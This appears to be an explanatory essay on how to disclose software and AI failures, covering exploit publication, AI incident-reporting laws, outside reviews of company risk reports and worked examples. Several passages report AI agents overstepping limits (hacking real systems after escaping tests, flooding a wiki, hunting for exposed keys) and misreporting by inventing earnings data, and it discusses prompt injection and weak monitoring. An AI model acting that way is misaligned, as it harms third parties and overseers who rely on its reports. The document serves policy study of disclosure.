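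Notices without details can also be too vague for defenders. Java4Shell affects only certain versions of Java on fairly recent Intel and AMD processors, and a busy server is much more exposed than an idle one. Kershaw explains that owners who couldn't update could switch off the vulnerable code with a start-up setting. Someone who knew only that Java had a flaw would have had to treat every server as exposed and could have done little to protect them. But announcing the setting would also show attackers which part of Java to study. A notice without details suits cases where people can prepare knowing only the product's name and the fix is only days away.

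A notice makes little sense for an assistant that runs on the company's own servers, because the travel company's customers have nothing to install. Unless they need to stop sending the assistant their emails, a notice would mainly alert attackers that the assistant is worth probing.

### Publish everything at once

Full disclosure today is mostly a last resort for people whose private reports go unanswered, as Khan's did at Cline. Some security companies also routinely publish working exploits once a fix exists. Douglas McKee, a director at Rapid7, one of these companies, defends the practice in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*.

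McKee argues that well-resourced attackers can write their own exploits, so withholding the code mainly hurts defenders, who need it to check whether their protections work. McKee thinks AI strengthens the case for publishing, because a model can turn an exploit into rules for detecting the attack in seconds. McKee concedes that public code makes attacks more likely, because unskilled attackers run it without understanding it, and that reckless disclosure does harm.

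The column doesn't compare flaws with and without public exploits, and its opening example counts against its argument. In December 2025, attackers used a public exploit for React2Shell, a flaw in a popular tool for building websites, against more than 50 organisations within hours. Rapid7 also has an interest in the publication of exploits because it maintains Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits for testing.

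AI weakens both the case for publishing exploits and the case against it. In an experiment by Wijayadi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 built an exploit from a patch for a little over $100. If agents can do this, defenders and skilled attackers both gain less from publication. It still helps people who couldn't build the exploit, who are mostly unskilled attackers and small defenders. Commercial models would probably refuse most strangers who asked for an attack, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 did much worse in that test. So for difficult flaws, a published exploit still gives many attackers something they couldn't easily get, and waiting a few weeks after the fix to publish does defenders fairly little harm.

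A finder whose private report goes unanswered can publish a warning without including instructions for the attack. Cline acted within half an hour of Khan's post, but it might well have acted as quickly on a level 2 report that named the vulnerable agent and told Cline to switch it off, but left out the working example. However, a maker that has ignored a detailed private report may also ignore a vague public one, and the finder would then have to publish more.

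### Report in confidence and publish a summary

The EU's AI Act already requires some confidential reporting. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These are incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. The Act's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Officials must protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

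California's 2025 law protecting some whistleblowers also gives makers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test and in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that combines and anonymises them.

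Since September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of ordinary software and connected devices to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product. Makers must also tell affected users what they can do about it.

Few of the failures in the earlier sections would fall under the two AI laws. A trick that costs a travel company a few thousand euros would do too little harm to qualify, and most near misses would not qualify either. The companies that most need the lesson may also learn nothing. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI companies find it legally and socially hard to share details privately with competitors, so they mainly learn about each other's safety work from what each one publishes.

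Independent reviewers are the other possible recipients. Anthropic publishes regular assessments of the risks from its models, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviews them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on the internal version of the August 2026 report. The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their makers didn't intend, had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

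Readers therefore learned that the monitoring was weaker than it looked (level 1) without seeing the examples. If those examples show what the monitoring misses, publishing them would help anyone trying to evade it, including a dishonest employee. Anthropic does not keep everything about its monitoring secret, though. The public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix describing how the company monitors internal use, including important limitations.

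### Security as an excuse

The same review supports a common suspicion that companies cite security to hide failures that are merely embarrassing. Outsiders can't easily test this because the evidence is in the withheld text. In the METR case, the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look better than it was, whatever the reason for the cuts.

OpenAI gave critics a clearer example of a company staying silent about a failure. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by the company's AI agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. Somebody had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised to set rules for disclosing misalignment.

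OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September, with six new cases. In one, a model looked for other people's exposed keys on GitHub and then made up earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee may flag a case, and that OpenAI publishes simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, typically those involving other companies, take longer. The company may issue an early notice, but security, legal and disclosure obligations can delay the details. OpenAI decides when those exceptions apply, and employees who disagree can appeal only to its senior leadership.

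The usual reply is that reviewers can see what the public can't, and there is some evidence that this works. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and judged the published evidence inadequate even though it agreed with the conclusion. Preparing for a review can also help. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found a fourth in August while assembling records for METR, because their first search had missed a set of records.

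A review's value depends on its terms. For the October review, Anthropic could redact any part or veto publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. But outsiders would not hear of a review that a company had blocked, so the published reviews could be disproportionately favorable. The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could still redact, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended on the missing material. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, writing that the July models had plausibly crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

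*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, that some of its people have close friends there, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The facts about social ties come from METR's own disclosure. These are strong objections to relying on METR as one would on a bank regulator, but weaker objections to having it review withheld material, because a reviewer without power can still embarrass a company by describing what it saw.

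Cotra, who works with METR but was giving a personal view, wants reviewers to publish the evidence itself wherever possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the reviewer. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. For attacks, companies could decide what to publish by level of detail. A company can nearly always publish that a failure happened, how serious it was and how long it lasted. It has a plausible security reason to delay publishing only the cause and the instructions for reproducing the failure, and that reason usually expires when the fix is in place.

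According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this embarrassing failure in August, when the gap was closed and no one could exploit it any longer. Most press coverage led with something else in the disclosure.

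### What candour can cost

Disclosing a failure can lead to an investigation. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An October article by The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, said that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, which could give the companies a defence.

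Disclosure is partly meant to prompt investigation, and the affected companies would hardly want regulators to ignore a failure. But if companies that disclose failures are investigated and those that stay silent aren't, others will learn to stay silent. Silence doesn't always prevent discovery, since outsiders found the traces in the wiki episode anyway, but traces inside a company's own systems are much easier to keep secret.

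Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discuss whether a regulator should run such a system. In American aviation, pilots and other aviation workers send reports to NASA, which can't fine anyone. NASA removes the names and publishes the results. The aviation regulator, a separate agency, usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. A similar system for AI would probably collect more reports of near misses than the Commission can, but it would work less well with only a handful of large companies, because anyone could guess which one had the incident.

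### Admit a weakness that has no fix

Developers can't fix a flaw before publishing it when no complete fix exists. OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have both openly said that prompt injection has no complete fix. Their admissions give attackers almost no new information, and they warn people who build on the models to limit what an assistant can do on its own.

The admission can also become a way to avoid responsibility. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that such issues are unsuited to reward schemes because nobody can fix them directly. They find it worrying that companies ship products that they admit can never be fully repaired, and compare this to the software industry's old habit of leaving customers to bear the risk. If a company treats every new injection as one more example of a known problem, it has no reason to record which injections work best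 or which products are worst affected.

An admission is therefore more useful when it includes numbers, such as Anthropic's success rates for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in different settings. A company could use those rates to choose between settings. An attacker could see which setting was weakest, but would still have had to find a working injection. Such figures go out of date quickly, though, and are hard to compare because each maker chooses its own tests.

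### Four failures

The table applies these options to four failures. The accident is Anthropic's, and the other three belong to the invented travel company.

| Failure | First step | What to publish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email component mislabels attachments | Tell its developers privately | Where and why, with the fix | Attacks on users who update late |
| The model sometimes obeys hidden instructions | Limit what the assistant can do | The weakness, its success rate and the safeguards | Some attackers become curious |
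| Test agents break into real systems | Tell the owners of the systems | What happened and why, without the owners' unfixed flaws | Investigation and bad press |
| Nobody checks refunds at night | Complain inside, with a deadline | Often nothing until the fix | Managers may ignore it |

The component has an ordinary bug, which coordinated disclosure handles well. The programmer who posted the cause on a public list should have used a private form. If the developers review the change privately and release the finished version at the same time as the code, attackers won't get the head start that Madhavapeddy may have given them. Full disclosure makes sense only if the developers don't respond, and then the post should start with how to switch the component off.

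When the weakness is in the model, limiting refunds before announcing it matters more than how the announcement is worded. Suppose a good injection works one time in fifty and the average refund is €600. An attacker who sends 200 emails can expect four refunds, or €2,400. If a person has to approve any refund above €100, the same emails earn at most about €400. With that limit in place, the company can admit the weakness publicly without attracting many attackers. It should send the email that worked to the model's maker, and to other companies running similar assistants if it has a way to reach them. Publishing the email would help small companies test their own assistants, but it would also reach fraudsters, and most of those companies have probably not added a limit yet.

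Anthropic's accident involved no attacker. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration gave the models internet access when their instructions said they had none. Publishing this helps attackers little and gives other labs that use similar tests a reason to check theirs. The exception is the flaws in other companies' systems that the models used to get in. Those are ordinary vulnerabilities, and the owners need time to fix them, so Anthropic was right to notify all the affected parties. A confidential report to a regulator alone would have protected the owners equally well but taught other labs nothing.

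The employee who knows that nobody checks refunds at night faces the hardest choice, since a private complaint harms the company least but may achieve nothing. The attack rates assumed earlier, 0.5 a month while the weakness is quiet and 10 a month once it is public, give a rough guide if the company always takes three days to fix the problem after deciding to act. Posting at once leads to an average of one attack. Complaining privately leads to an average of 0.05 attacks if managers act, and 1.5 if they do nothing for a month and the employee then posts. The private complaint is therefore better if managers are more than about a third likely to act.

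That leaves out the danger to the employee, who may lose their job either way. It also assumes the eventual post reveals as much as the original. A post saying the company has ignored a warning about its refund assistant since spring would embarrass managers about as much, without telling strangers to write to the claims inbox at night.
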